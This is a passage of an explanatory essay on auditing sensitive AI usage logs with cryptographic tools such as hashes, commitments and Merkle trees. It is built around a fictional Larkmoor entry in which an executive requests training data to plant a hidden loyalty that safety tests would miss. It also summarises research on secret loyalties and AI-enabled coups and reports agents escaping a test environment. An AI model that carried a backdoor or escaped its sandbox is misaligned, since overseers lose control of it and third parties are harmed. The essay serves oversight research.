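# Auditing sensitive AI usage logs without exposing their contents

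## Why the records must be checked and why they must stay closed

Each entry in a usage log records who used an AI model, when, under what authority, and with what prompt and output. An auditor is a person or body outside the logged activity that checks the log against stated rules. The most important entries come from privileged use, which is use by people with unusual access. These people are either government officials or company insiders who can use versions of a model the public never sees. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the models they run in-house, uses "privileged access" in much the same sense, but also applies it to AI systems that work inside the company.

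AI usage logs that could expose an abuse also hold private conversations, trade secrets and, in government, classified work. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have developed ways to prove facts about data without revealing the data, which could let an auditor check a log while most of it stays hidden. How to audit these logs has become a practical question. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

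### One entry

Larkmoor is a fictional AI company, and Dana Voss is its vice president for research. One entry in its log looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Dana Voss |
| Time | 9 March, 23:42 |
| Authority | Exemption 12: use of a model without refusal training, for research on hidden loyalties. Approved by Voss's deputy |
| Prompt | A request for training examples that would make Larkmoor's next model favor orders from one account, with no change in its scores on the company's safety tests. Voss pastes in a page of internal code and three real customer conversations as samples of style |
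| Output | 400 training examples, and a note on which safety tests would miss them |

The first three fields already give an auditor reason to ask questions, because they show a senior person working near midnight with a model that will not refuse her, on the approval of someone who reports to her. The prompt and output look worse, but they could be identical whether or not Voss is doing anything wrong. She may be planting a hidden loyalty in the next model, or she may be building a deliberately disloyal test model so that her colleagues can practice finding the flaw, as the exemption describes. To tell which, the auditor needs facts from outside the entry: what Voss's duties are, which model's training data the 400 examples ended up in, and whether she made similar requests on other nights.

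If the entry leaks, strangers can read about a diagnosis that one of the three customers had shared with the model, and rivals get a page of Larkmoor's code. If Voss was doing honest research, she faces an accusation that she can answer only by disclosing more of that research. The output also contains usable instructions for creating a hidden loyalty and a list of the tests that would fail to catch it, so the leak harms people who have never dealt with Larkmoor.

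### The case for checking

The most developed argument for watching people in Voss's position comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). It begins with the fact that rulers need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that enough refusals can stop a coup. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI systems do the work instead, the people who might refuse orders or tell a journalist are gone.

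Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could give power to very few people. A leader could staff an institution with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it passes its tests but later secretly serves someone else. Because models help to build their successors, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty to the next. Or a handful of people could keep the best AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to themselves. They think the leaders of AI projects pose a greater risk of creating secret loyalties than foreign adversaries or government officials do, so an entry like Voss's deserves a second look.

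Davidson and colleagues want models trained to refuse to help with a coup, but they give reasons why a model will still comply with some harmful requests. There is no clear line between some steps toward a coup and legal activity such as lobbying. Finding a software flaw to exploit it looks much like finding it to patch it. Some patterns appear only across many sessions, and a senior executive may be able to demand a model with no guardrails. So they ask companies to log activity, along with context about each user's role and duties, and review it afterwards.

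Their more specific requests are scattered through the paper and its appendix:

- Companies should log internal use and review it for attempts to get around security or insert secret loyalties. The logs could extend to researchers' own machines and to the written reasoning of AI systems that help with model development.
- Access to guardrail-free models could run only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or could require permission from several people.
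- Where research has both good and bad uses, a company could allow it by default, log it, and later compare it with the official duties of the person who did it. Projects that use a lot of computing power deserve a deeper review.
- Several people, with AI assistance, should review offensive hacking work and early defensive work. The company should also be able to argue that nobody can compromise the monitoring system itself.
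- If a company does not share a powerful capability with trusted outsiders, those outsiders should at least be able to monitor its use, from saved logs and transcripts.

They ask governments to make such measures compulsory through procurement terms, regulation and legislation, and ask both the executive and the legislature to build the technical skill to oversee AI projects. Forethought also recommends comprehensive logging of the government's own AI use. But it notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the AI provider keeps no prompts or outputs and so has none to show an auditor.

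The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, thought plausible within five or ten years. The description of a podcast interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, mentions an estimated 10% likelihood of a coup over the next 30 years. That figure is a judgment, and the description gives no calculation to support it. But someone who finds coups far-fetched could still want the same logs for either of two other reasons. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls on companies to log and analyze all internal use of their frontier models because the AI itself might scheme against its makers. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report signs of insider threats,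 mainly in confidence to regulators.

A harder objection is that anyone powerful enough to stage a coup can switch the logging off. Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they answer that many people who would seize power are opportunists who act only when a clear chance comes up, and that removing a safeguard gets harder once other powerful people rely on it. This seems right for abuse that takes months of requests, but it does little to address a single decisive act. They acknowledge in a footnote that review after the fact helps significantly only where the culprit needs many bad responses from a model, and that in a military system one might be enough.

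### The case for keeping the log closed

Davidson and colleagues say that if preventing coups were the only aim, publishing everything about how companies use AI would be ideal. They accept that national security, the risk of misuse and intellectual property sometimes rule this out. For high-stakes uses that can't be fully published, they propose publishing redacted versions and sharing the unredacted information with many employees, officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies. Independent auditors would have enough access to check that the redactions are fair.

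This works badly for Voss's entry. Every added reader could leak the diagnosis or the recipe. Larkmoor would choose the redactions, and an auditor who wanted to check them would have to read the text underneath. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) face the same tension when they propose that audits cover companies' internal use of AI and rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". As long as access means reading, deeper access is less secure.

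Companies already resist much smaller requests. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write that firms are reluctant to give auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and personal information. They describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

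Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have company staff watch them work. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. The sources are anonymous, but the overlap is plausible, since the page of code in Voss's entry is both a trade secret and evidence.

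Usage logs make this worse in one respect. In a dispute over trade secrets, the company can bargain for itself, but a customer whose diagnosis is in the logs takes no part in the negotiation and will probably never learn that it happened.

### Three questions for a log

An auditor at Larkmoor has three different questions to ask: whether anyone has altered the log, whether people followed the rules, and what a given entry says. But people arguing over access often treat it as one decision, whether to let the auditor in or keep the auditor out.

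Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A log can be intact and still record many violations. If Voss deletes her entry, the remaining entries may all obey the rules even though the log is incomplete. An auditor cannot tell from reading the 9 March entry whether someone edited it on the 10th.

The questions also differ in how much of the logs must be disclosed to answer them. An auditor can detect alterations without any of the contents leaving Larkmoor. This requires only short fingerprints of the entries, taken when the entries are recorded and kept where Larkmoor cannot change them. The fingerprints are usually combined in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that summarizes a whole log in one short value.

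How to check whether people followed a rule depends on the rule. Checking "Nobody may approve an exemption for their own boss" requires only two fields and a staff list, so Larkmoor could prove that the rule held for every entry without opening any. Checking "Nobody may use the model to deceive the board" requires judgment about the text, so a person or software has to read it, though software could do this and report only a verdict.

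Answering the third question requires revealing the contents. The question should come up rarely, and only under a release order, which is a warrant or recorded board vote that authorizes opening named entries. Even then, an auditor sees only what the log holds, so if Voss used a model that kept no record, the audit can't recover that session.

Some experimental evidence supports matching an auditor's access to the question being asked. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit of AI models while varying the auditor's access, data and computing power. More queries and a larger analysis program helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to the internals was decisive, however, for catching a developer who had swapped in false answers. The study tested models, many of them very small, and not usage logs, so it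 offers log audits only the general lesson that more access is worth requesting when the question requires it.

### The tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from any piece of data. Under a common procedure called SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an input too unpredictable to guess. Davidson and colleagues suggest hashing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and storing the hash in several safe places. A later mismatch would show that someone had tampered with the model.

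A *digital signature* ties data to whoever holds a secret key. The signer computes it from the data and the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If Larkmoor's server signs "Voss, 23:42" and somebody changes the line to "Voss, 13:42", the check fails. The usual standard, described in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), is that even a forger who has seen many signed messages cannot feasibly sign a new one. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true, because the server can sign a false entry as easily as a correct one.

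*Public-key encryption* lets anyone encrypt a message that only the owner of a secret key can decrypt. In a toy version, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The number 5 becomes 125, which leaves a remainder of 26. To decrypt it, the owner raises 26 to a secret exponent, 7, and divides by 33 again, which leaves 5. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the secret exponent, so real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can feasibly factor. Larkmoor's server could encrypt each entry this way without holding any key that decrypts it.

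A *commitment* is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose Larkmoor wants to fix its decision on an exemption, which is either "approved" or "refused". It adds a long random number, called a salt, to the word and publishes the hash of the two together. Balan and colleagues give the two key properties of a commitment. It is *hiding*, meaning that outsiders learn nothing about the decision from the string. Without the salt, they could hash both words and see which one matched. It is also *binding*, meaning that Larkmoor cannot later find a different salt that produces the same string from the other word.

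*Secret sharing* splits a secret among several people so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing. If the secret is 7, we can draw a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, reaching heights 10, 13 and 16 at steps one, two and three. Three people each get one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7, but one person can't, because a line from any starting height could pass through a single point. Real schemes use remainders, as in the encryption example, so that one share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. Threshold decryption splits a decryption key in this way, so decryption works only when a set number of key holders contribute, each with one share.

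A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, you can prove to a color-blind friend that two balls he thinks are identical are different colors, without revealing which is red and which is green. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. You can always tell, but someone guessing would be right only half the time, and would get twenty rounds in a row right about once in a million tries. After twenty correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ. Larkmoor could use a mathematical version of this test to show that no deputy had approved a boss's exemption, without naming anybody.

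*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three companies want to know how many insider accounts they suspended in total, and their counts are 4, 9 and 2. Each company splits its count into three random parts that add up to it (the first might use 7, −5 and 2), keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to 15. No company sees another's count, provided that no two pool the parts they received. The total still reveals some information, since the company with 4 can subtract its own count and learn that the other two suspended 11 between them.

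*Sealed hardware*, also called a trusted execution environment or enclave, is an area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read what runs inside. *Attestation* is the hardware's signed statement of exactly which program it is running. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes how two parties who distrust each other could use both. The parties sign a plan that lists the program and the outputs it may release. They then encrypt their data with the hardware's public key and send it in, and each receives only the agreed outputs. For example, the program might compare Larkmoor's log with an auditor's list of suspicious patterns and release only the number of matching entries, such as 3. Both parties have to trust the chip's maker. If the program is an AI model that judges entries, attestation can show that this model ran, but not whether it judged them well.

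## Deciding what to record and who may learn what

About 400 people at Larkmoor have privileged use of its models, and they add 2 million entries to the log every quarter. Reading each entry for one minute would take 33,000 hours, the work of more than 60 full-time readers, so nobody would read the whole log even if it held no secrets. Larkmoor has to decide what its server will record and who may learn each part before the first entry, because no audit can recover a field the server never saved. Recording more also increases the amount of data that could leak or end up in a court case.

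### What goes into an entry

The 9 March entry lacked the context an auditor would need to judge Dana Voss's request. Larkmoor can record much of it with a few more fields: her role on that date, a session number shared by all the requests she made in one sitting, the model version and its settings, and a hash of each file she saved from the output. If a file with the same hash later turns up in the training data of Larkmoor's next model, the auditor knows where the 400 examples went. Changing one character in the file would change the hash, though, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence in Voss's favor.

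The approval gets its own entry, and Voss's entry points to it. The auditor can then see who approved the exemption and whether the approval came before or after the request.

Some of these fields record what the server observed, such as which account sent the request, when, and to which model. Others record only what a person typed, such as Voss's statement that she was researching hidden loyalties. Larkmoor should therefore mark stated purposes as claims. It should also restrict the authority field to a fixed list of exemptions and approvers, because a program can check an exemption number against a rule, but a person has to interpret a phrase like "urgent work for the leadership team".

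### What an entry gives away

An outsider can learn four things from a log entry: that it exists, when someone made it, what it contains, and how it relates to other entries. Confidentiality usually means hiding the content, but that leaves the other three exposed.

Sometimes the very existence of a log entry or an account is secret. If Larkmoor has told its board that nobody used Exemption 12 this year, a single entry under that exemption contradicts that statement, whatever the prompt was. An intelligence agency may not want anyone to know that it has an account.

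Relations between entries can identify people whose names the log hides. Suppose the auditor sees only that person 212 approved forty requests from person 17 and none from anyone else. With a staff list, the auditor can guess that 212 is a deputy and 17 is the boss. But these relations are also what the auditor most needs, since a rule against approving an exemption for your own boss can't be checked without them.

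The timing of requests can reveal plans. A burst from the launch team suggests a release date, and a burst from a bank's merger department suggests a takeover. Larkmoor can reduce this risk by publishing one fingerprint an hour for all the entries in that hour, so that Voss's request at 23:42 is grouped with others. That group might contain only thirty requests, whereas one at midday would contain a thousand or more. The method therefore gives the least protection in quiet hours, which are the ones that interest auditors most.

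### Personal privacy

The customer with the diagnosis has the strongest privacy claim in the 9 March entry, having never dealt with Voss and not knowing that she pasted in the conversation. Removing the customer's name may not help much, because a rare illness, a small town and an employer can be enough to identify someone.

Voss has a weaker claim because she was using her employer's system for work and knew that it kept a log. Still, most of the 400 people with privileged use do nothing wrong, and some of them will ask a model about a custody dispute or a health scare. If they believe that an auditor reads everything, they will take those questions to tools that Larkmoor does not log, and may take some of their research there too.

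### Trade secrets

US law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An owner who shows it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement keeps the protection, but a leak can end the protection permanently. This helps explain why companies bargain so hard over what evaluators may see and publish.

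Three kinds of trade secret are common in usage logs, and they call for different treatment. The first is customers' code. For example, an engineer at a chip designer might paste in part of the code for an unreleased processor and ask why the chip overheats. The code belongs to the chip designer, so Larkmoor has no right to waive its secrecy, and its contract may forbid it to show the code to anyone else, including auditors. Larkmoor would have to add a clause allowing audits to its customer contracts before an audit took place.

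Unreleased research belongs to Larkmoor itself. Voss's page of internal code might describe a training method that would save a rival months of work. This kind of secret loses value as rivals find the method themselves or Larkmoor publishes it. After a year, an auditor might reasonably get access to material that Larkmoor would fight to protect today.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's request, for example to tell a model which products to recommend. Companies treat these as secrets, but a system prompt can also hide an abuse in a single line, such as "Give priority to requests from this account." Thousands of entries may share the same system prompt, so Larkmoor can have reviewers approve the text once and store its hash. Any hidden line would change the hash, so the auditor can check that every entry used an approved version without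 reading any of the entries.

The law already allows some exceptions to these claims. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime, is immune from liability. A Larkmoor employee who saw Voss's entry and suspected a crime could use this exception, but it does not give an auditor the right to search for such entries.

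### Classified work

Nobody at Larkmoor can agree to show classified text to a person without a clearance, although a customer can let an auditor read about an illness and a company can let one read its code. Even a cleared auditor needs a reason to see the particular material.

Executive Order 13526, which has set the US classification rules since 2009, forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment, so an official's abuse is not in itself a legitimate secret. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. A usage log is such a compilation. One request to translate a weather report from a foreign port reveals little, but sixty such requests in a week about the same port may reveal an operation. An auditor who receives only fields from a government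 log that seem harmless individually may therefore still hold classified information.

### Laws and contracts that create or delete logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the providers of these systems and the organizations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act also requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

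These duties were due to begin for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. The exemptions matter more here than the delay. The Act does not cover research and testing on a system before it reaches the market, which probably describes Voss's work, or systems used exclusively for defense or national security. It would cover a police force that used AI to weigh evidence, but the insiders and officials who most worry Davidson and colleagues can mostly work outside its scope.

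But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, so Larkmoor has to state a purpose and a period. Keeping the data indefinitely in case it is needed would be hard to defend. Larkmoor chooses two years because a loyalty planted in one model might be discovered only in its successor.

Under the GDPR, people can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The exception for legal duties doesn't cover a voluntary audit log, so Larkmoor would have to argue that catching insiders outweighs the wishes of the person asking. A law requiring Larkmoor to keep the log would make refusal easier to defend.

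Suppose the customer with the diagnosis asks for erasure. Deleting the conversation from the customer's chat history leaves the copy in Voss's prompt. Deleting Voss's whole entry would destroy the evidence against her, and insiders would learn to paste a European customer's data into every incriminating request. It would be better for the server to store pasted material separately, so that Larkmoor can erase it (perhaps by destroying its decryption key) and keep the rest of the entry.

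Under a zero data retention contract, the provider keeps no prompts or outputs, but it usually records the account and the amount of use for billing. An auditor therefore has some evidence that the system was used and when, but no content. Hospitals, banks and law firms want such terms because a provider cannot leak or surrender text it does not have.

The customer could keep the log instead. Its server would store each prompt and output, and the provider would hold only a commitment to them. If the customer later produced an altered entry, it would not match the commitment. If the customer produced nothing, the auditor would at least know that an entry was missing. The contract should explicitly allow the provider to keep these commitments, because a customer could fairly object that a promise to keep nothing rules them out too. Whether this arrangement could work for officials depends on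 what government contracts allow, particularly the Pentagon's. Larkmoor's own staff are a simpler case, since the company can refuse to offer zero data retention for privileged use.

### The ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case against OpenAI shows that a court can override a company's deletion rules. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles unlawfully, and they wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI told its users that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention agreements. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved.

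In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones. Wang held that users were protected well enough by the removal of those details and by a court order restricting who could read the conversations. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and the users had no say in either ruling.

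Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026, after the handover, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content in ChatGPT's training data and outputs. Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of hiding samples of tens of millions of conversations and making the data it handed over unfit for analysis. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary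 judgment, which could decide the case without a trial.

I would not infer from one side's motion that OpenAI destroyed evidence.

Still, better records would have narrowed both disputes. Fingerprints held outside the company would have shown whether any conversations were missing. A search program that both sides had inspected could have picked out the relevant conversations, so the publishers' lawyers would not have needed all 20 million.

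### What US law protects

A government that wants Larkmoor's log faces constitutional limits that a private auditor does not. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines those limits for cloud companies that rent out computing power. The note applies to AI usage logs only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to be useful.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but under the third-party doctrine it does not protect information that a person voluntarily gives to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the police could obtain the numbers a person had dialed, which the phone company recorded for its own business, and distinguished them from what the caller said. Lu concludes that records such as how much computing a customer bought probably fall outside the amendment, while encrypted content stays protected.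 By that reasoning, the amendment would protect the prompt and output in Larkmoor's logs but not the user, the time or the model.

The protected part of a usage log has a weaker claim to privacy than the data of Lu's cloud customers. She argues, in part, that customers who encrypt their data and keep the keys have shown that they expect privacy. But a model has to process a prompt in readable form, and in an ordinary service the provider can read it too. Courts also disagree about whether people give up their privacy by accepting terms of service. Lu describes one court that found a user had consented to Microsoft scanning his files, and another that held that customers still had an expectation of privacy in their email even though their internet provider had a right to access it.

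Another disagreement concerns files that a company's software flags but no employee opens. The government may generally repeat a search that a private company has already made on its own initiative, but may not go further. Two federal appeals courts have concluded that an official who reads such a file goes further, and two have concluded that the official does not. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, Larkmoor should expect officials to need a warrant before they read an entry that only software has scanned. If a law forced Larkmoor to search its log for the government, a court might treat the company as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the company's own searches.

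Lu's second argument concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. She thinks courts would accept a duty to report plain facts, such as when someone trained a model, but would look more closely at a duty to judge whether a use was malicious. She thinks a duty to build a way around a company's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. This last claim seems the weakest. It depends on treating encryption code as a statement of the company's views on privacy, which several scholars dispute, and the court later withdrew the best-known decision behind it. Even if the claim is right, Larkmoor could still choose to build a log that others can help to open.

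### What the White House accord adds

The audits that six US companies have promised are also voluntary. The companies promised them in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which they signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

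Stan reports that the deadline for hiring an auditor, forming the internal team and announcing a roadmap for technical safety controls is 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that, by the same day, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

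The accord's controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems they should not access. As Mascellino describes them, the controls do not mention people who misuse a model, so an auditor could fulfill the accord at Larkmoor without asking about Voss. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow scope or assess controls it helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection still holds. A company that wants its log audited has to include the log in the auditor's contract.

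### Larkmoor's table

Suppose Larkmoor does so. It hires an outside audit firm and names five key holders: its general counsel, the chair of its independent board committee, a retired judge, a privacy organization and a university's computer security group. Three of the five must act together to decrypt an entry, so the two with ties to Larkmoor can neither open one by themselves nor block the other three.

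The company then settles what each party may learn:

| Field | Larkmoor's log staff | Auditor, routinely | Auditor, under a release order | Key holders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number | Yes | Yes | Yes | If named in the order | Quarterly total |
| User and role | No | Pseudonym | Yes | If named in the order | No |
| Time | Yes | The hour | To the minute | If named in the order | No |
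| Authority and approval | No | Exemption number, and proof that the approver was entitled to approve | Yes | If named in the order | Total per exemption |
| Model and settings | No | Whether the model had refusal training | Yes | If named in the order | No |
| Links to other entries and files | No | Links between entries | Yes | No | No |
| System prompt | No | Whether it matches an approved version | Yes | No | No |
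| Prompt and output | No | Verdict from software | Yes | No | No |

The server encrypts each entry on arrival, so the staff who run it can see that entries are coming in but not what they contain. Key holders read the release order and decide whether to contribute their key shares, but only the auditor receives the decrypted text. Key holders therefore judge the reasons for opening an entry without seeing whether it is incriminating.

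The riskiest cells are the pseudonym and the links between entries. Together they let the auditor notice that one person made similar requests on eleven nights, but they also let a determined auditor work out that this person is Voss. Larkmoor issues new pseudonyms each quarter, which limits how much history anyone can piece together but also makes it harder to spot abuse that runs from March into April. Larkmoor could hide the links and rely on proofs instead, but then the auditor would find only the patterns that someone had written a rule for.

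Publishing a total for each exemption can also reveal what a team is doing. If only one team works under Exemption 12, rivals can infer its activity from a jump from 3 entries to 300. Larkmoor therefore reports any total below 50 as "fewer than 50" and rounds the rest.

Customers have no column because they have no regular access to the log. If the auditor opens an entry that contains a customer's conversation, Larkmoor tells the customer afterwards, unless a court forbids it. The customer with the diagnosis would then learn that an auditor had read the conversation and that Voss had pasted it into a prompt.

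## Making changes to the log detectable

Larkmoor's table sets who may read an entry, but it does not stop the log staff from deleting one. Encryption does not stop them from replacing one either, since they can encrypt an invented entry with the public key and put it in place of the 9 March entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest operator from altering or destroying records it holds, so they aim to detect the changes instead. Someone outside the company holds a short value, and if anyone changes the log, the log no longer matches that value.

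### From a chain to a tree

Larkmoor could simply send its auditor the hash of every entry. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a quarter's 2 million entries would come to 64 MB, and the auditor would have to store all of it. A *hash chain* reduces this to a single value:

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is the fingerprint of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the server joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. Each value in the chain therefore depends on every entry up to that point. If someone changes entry 5, C_5 changes, and so does every later value, including the one the auditor holds.

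With a chain, an auditor needs a lot of data to check a single entry. Voss's entry of 9 March would be roughly number 1.5 million in its quarter. To show that it led to the latest value, Larkmoor would have to supply the fingerprints of the 500,000 entries that came after it, or 16 MB. By Crosby and Wallach's figures, checking one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million takes 800 MB with a chain and 3 KB with a tree.

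A Merkle tree hashes each log entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left.

### A tree with four entries

You can work through a small tree by hand with a toy hash. The hash of a pair of numbers is the last two digits of 7 times the left number plus 3 times the right. In this example, the log holds four entries, whose hashes are 12 (an engineer's test), 47 (the deputy's approval), 58 (Voss's request) and 30 (a colleague's request a few minutes later).

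```
            63   root
          /    \
        25      96
       /  \    /  \
     12    47 58   30
```

The left pair gives 7 × 12 + 3 × 47 = 225, which becomes 25. The right pair gives 7 × 58 + 3 × 30 = 496, which becomes 96. Those two give 7 × 25 + 3 × 96 = 463, so the root is 63.

Suppose an auditor holds only the number 63, and Larkmoor opens Voss's entry. To prove that the entry is in the log, Larkmoor also gives the auditor the entry's position and two numbers, 30 and 25, which together form an *inclusion proof*. The auditor hashes the entry to get 58, combines 58 with 30 to get 96, and combines 25 with 96 to get 63. If someone had edited the entry so that it hashed to 59, the same steps would give 3 and then 84 instead of 63, and the auditor would know something was wrong.

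A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Before the colleague's request arrived, the log had three entries. The third had no partner yet, so the server combined it directly with 25, and the root was 7 × 25 + 3 × 58 = 349, or 49. An auditor who kept the 49 and now receives the 63 wants to check that the first three entries are unchanged. Larkmoor sends 25, 58 and 30. The auditor recomputes the old root, 49, from 25 and 58, and the new root, 63, from all three numbers. The same 25 and 58 went into both roots, so the auditor has confirmed that the first three entries have not changed without reading any of them.

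The toy hash has only a hundred possible results, so a forger would find a false entry that fits after about a hundred tries. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results. Real trees also need to distinguish entries from pairs of hashes, which the toy doesn't do. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise a dishonest operator could present a pair of hashes as an entry, and the root would still match.

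### Two million entries

Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. Twenty levels can hold 1,048,576 entries and 21 can hold 2,097,152, so Larkmoor's log for the quarter needs 21. An inclusion proof for Voss's entry therefore contains 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for the same log needs at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

The fingerprint Larkmoor publishes every hour is the root of this tree. The auditor can use these roots to detect backdating as well as edits and deletions. Suppose Voss had no approval on 9 March, and her deputy writes one the next morning and dates it 8 March. The server will sign an entry with any date. But new entries can only go at the end of the log, and the auditor already holds the root from midnight on 9 March. The approval would therefore appear after all the entries that root covers, including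 the request it was meant to authorize.

### Guessing what a hash hides

An inclusion proof gives the auditor hashes of other people's entries. In the four-entry tree, the auditor who checked Voss's request also received 30, the hash of her colleague's request. Anyone who has such a hash can guess what the entry says and hash the guess to see if it matches.

Approvals are the easiest entries to guess because they contain no free text. Suppose an approval records the approver, the user, the exemption and the time to the second. With 400 possible people in each role, 40 exemptions and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 550 billion possible approvals for a given date. A fast graphics card computes around 20 billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in under half a minute. If Larkmoor hashed prompts separately, short prompts would not be much safer. Four words from a vocabulary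 of 2,000 make 16 trillion combinations, which the same card could try in 13 minutes.

Salting each entry prevents this. If the salt is 32 random bytes long, a guesser would also have to pick the right one out of about 10^77. The details matter:

- Every entry needs its own salt. If entries shared one, opening a single entry would reveal it, and the auditor could then test guesses against all the others.
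- The salt needs a fixed length. Otherwise Larkmoor could later claim that the first few characters of an entry were the end of its salt, and open the same hash as a different entry.
- The server has to keep the salt with the encrypted entry, because without it nobody can show that the text matches the hash.

Larkmoor can go further and salt each field separately. The entry's hash then covers the field commitments, so the company can reveal the model name without revealing the prompt. Separate salts also let Larkmoor erase a single field, such as the customer's diagnosis, by destroying the text and its salt while leaving the commitment in the tree. Every proof still works, and nobody can test a guess about the diagnosis against the commitment.

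### Pedersen commitments

A salted hash hides an entry only as long as nobody can search through the salts or find a flaw in the hash function. That seems a safe bet for the two years that Larkmoor keeps its log. Torben Pedersen, a cryptographer, described a commitment in 1991 that does not depend on such a bet:

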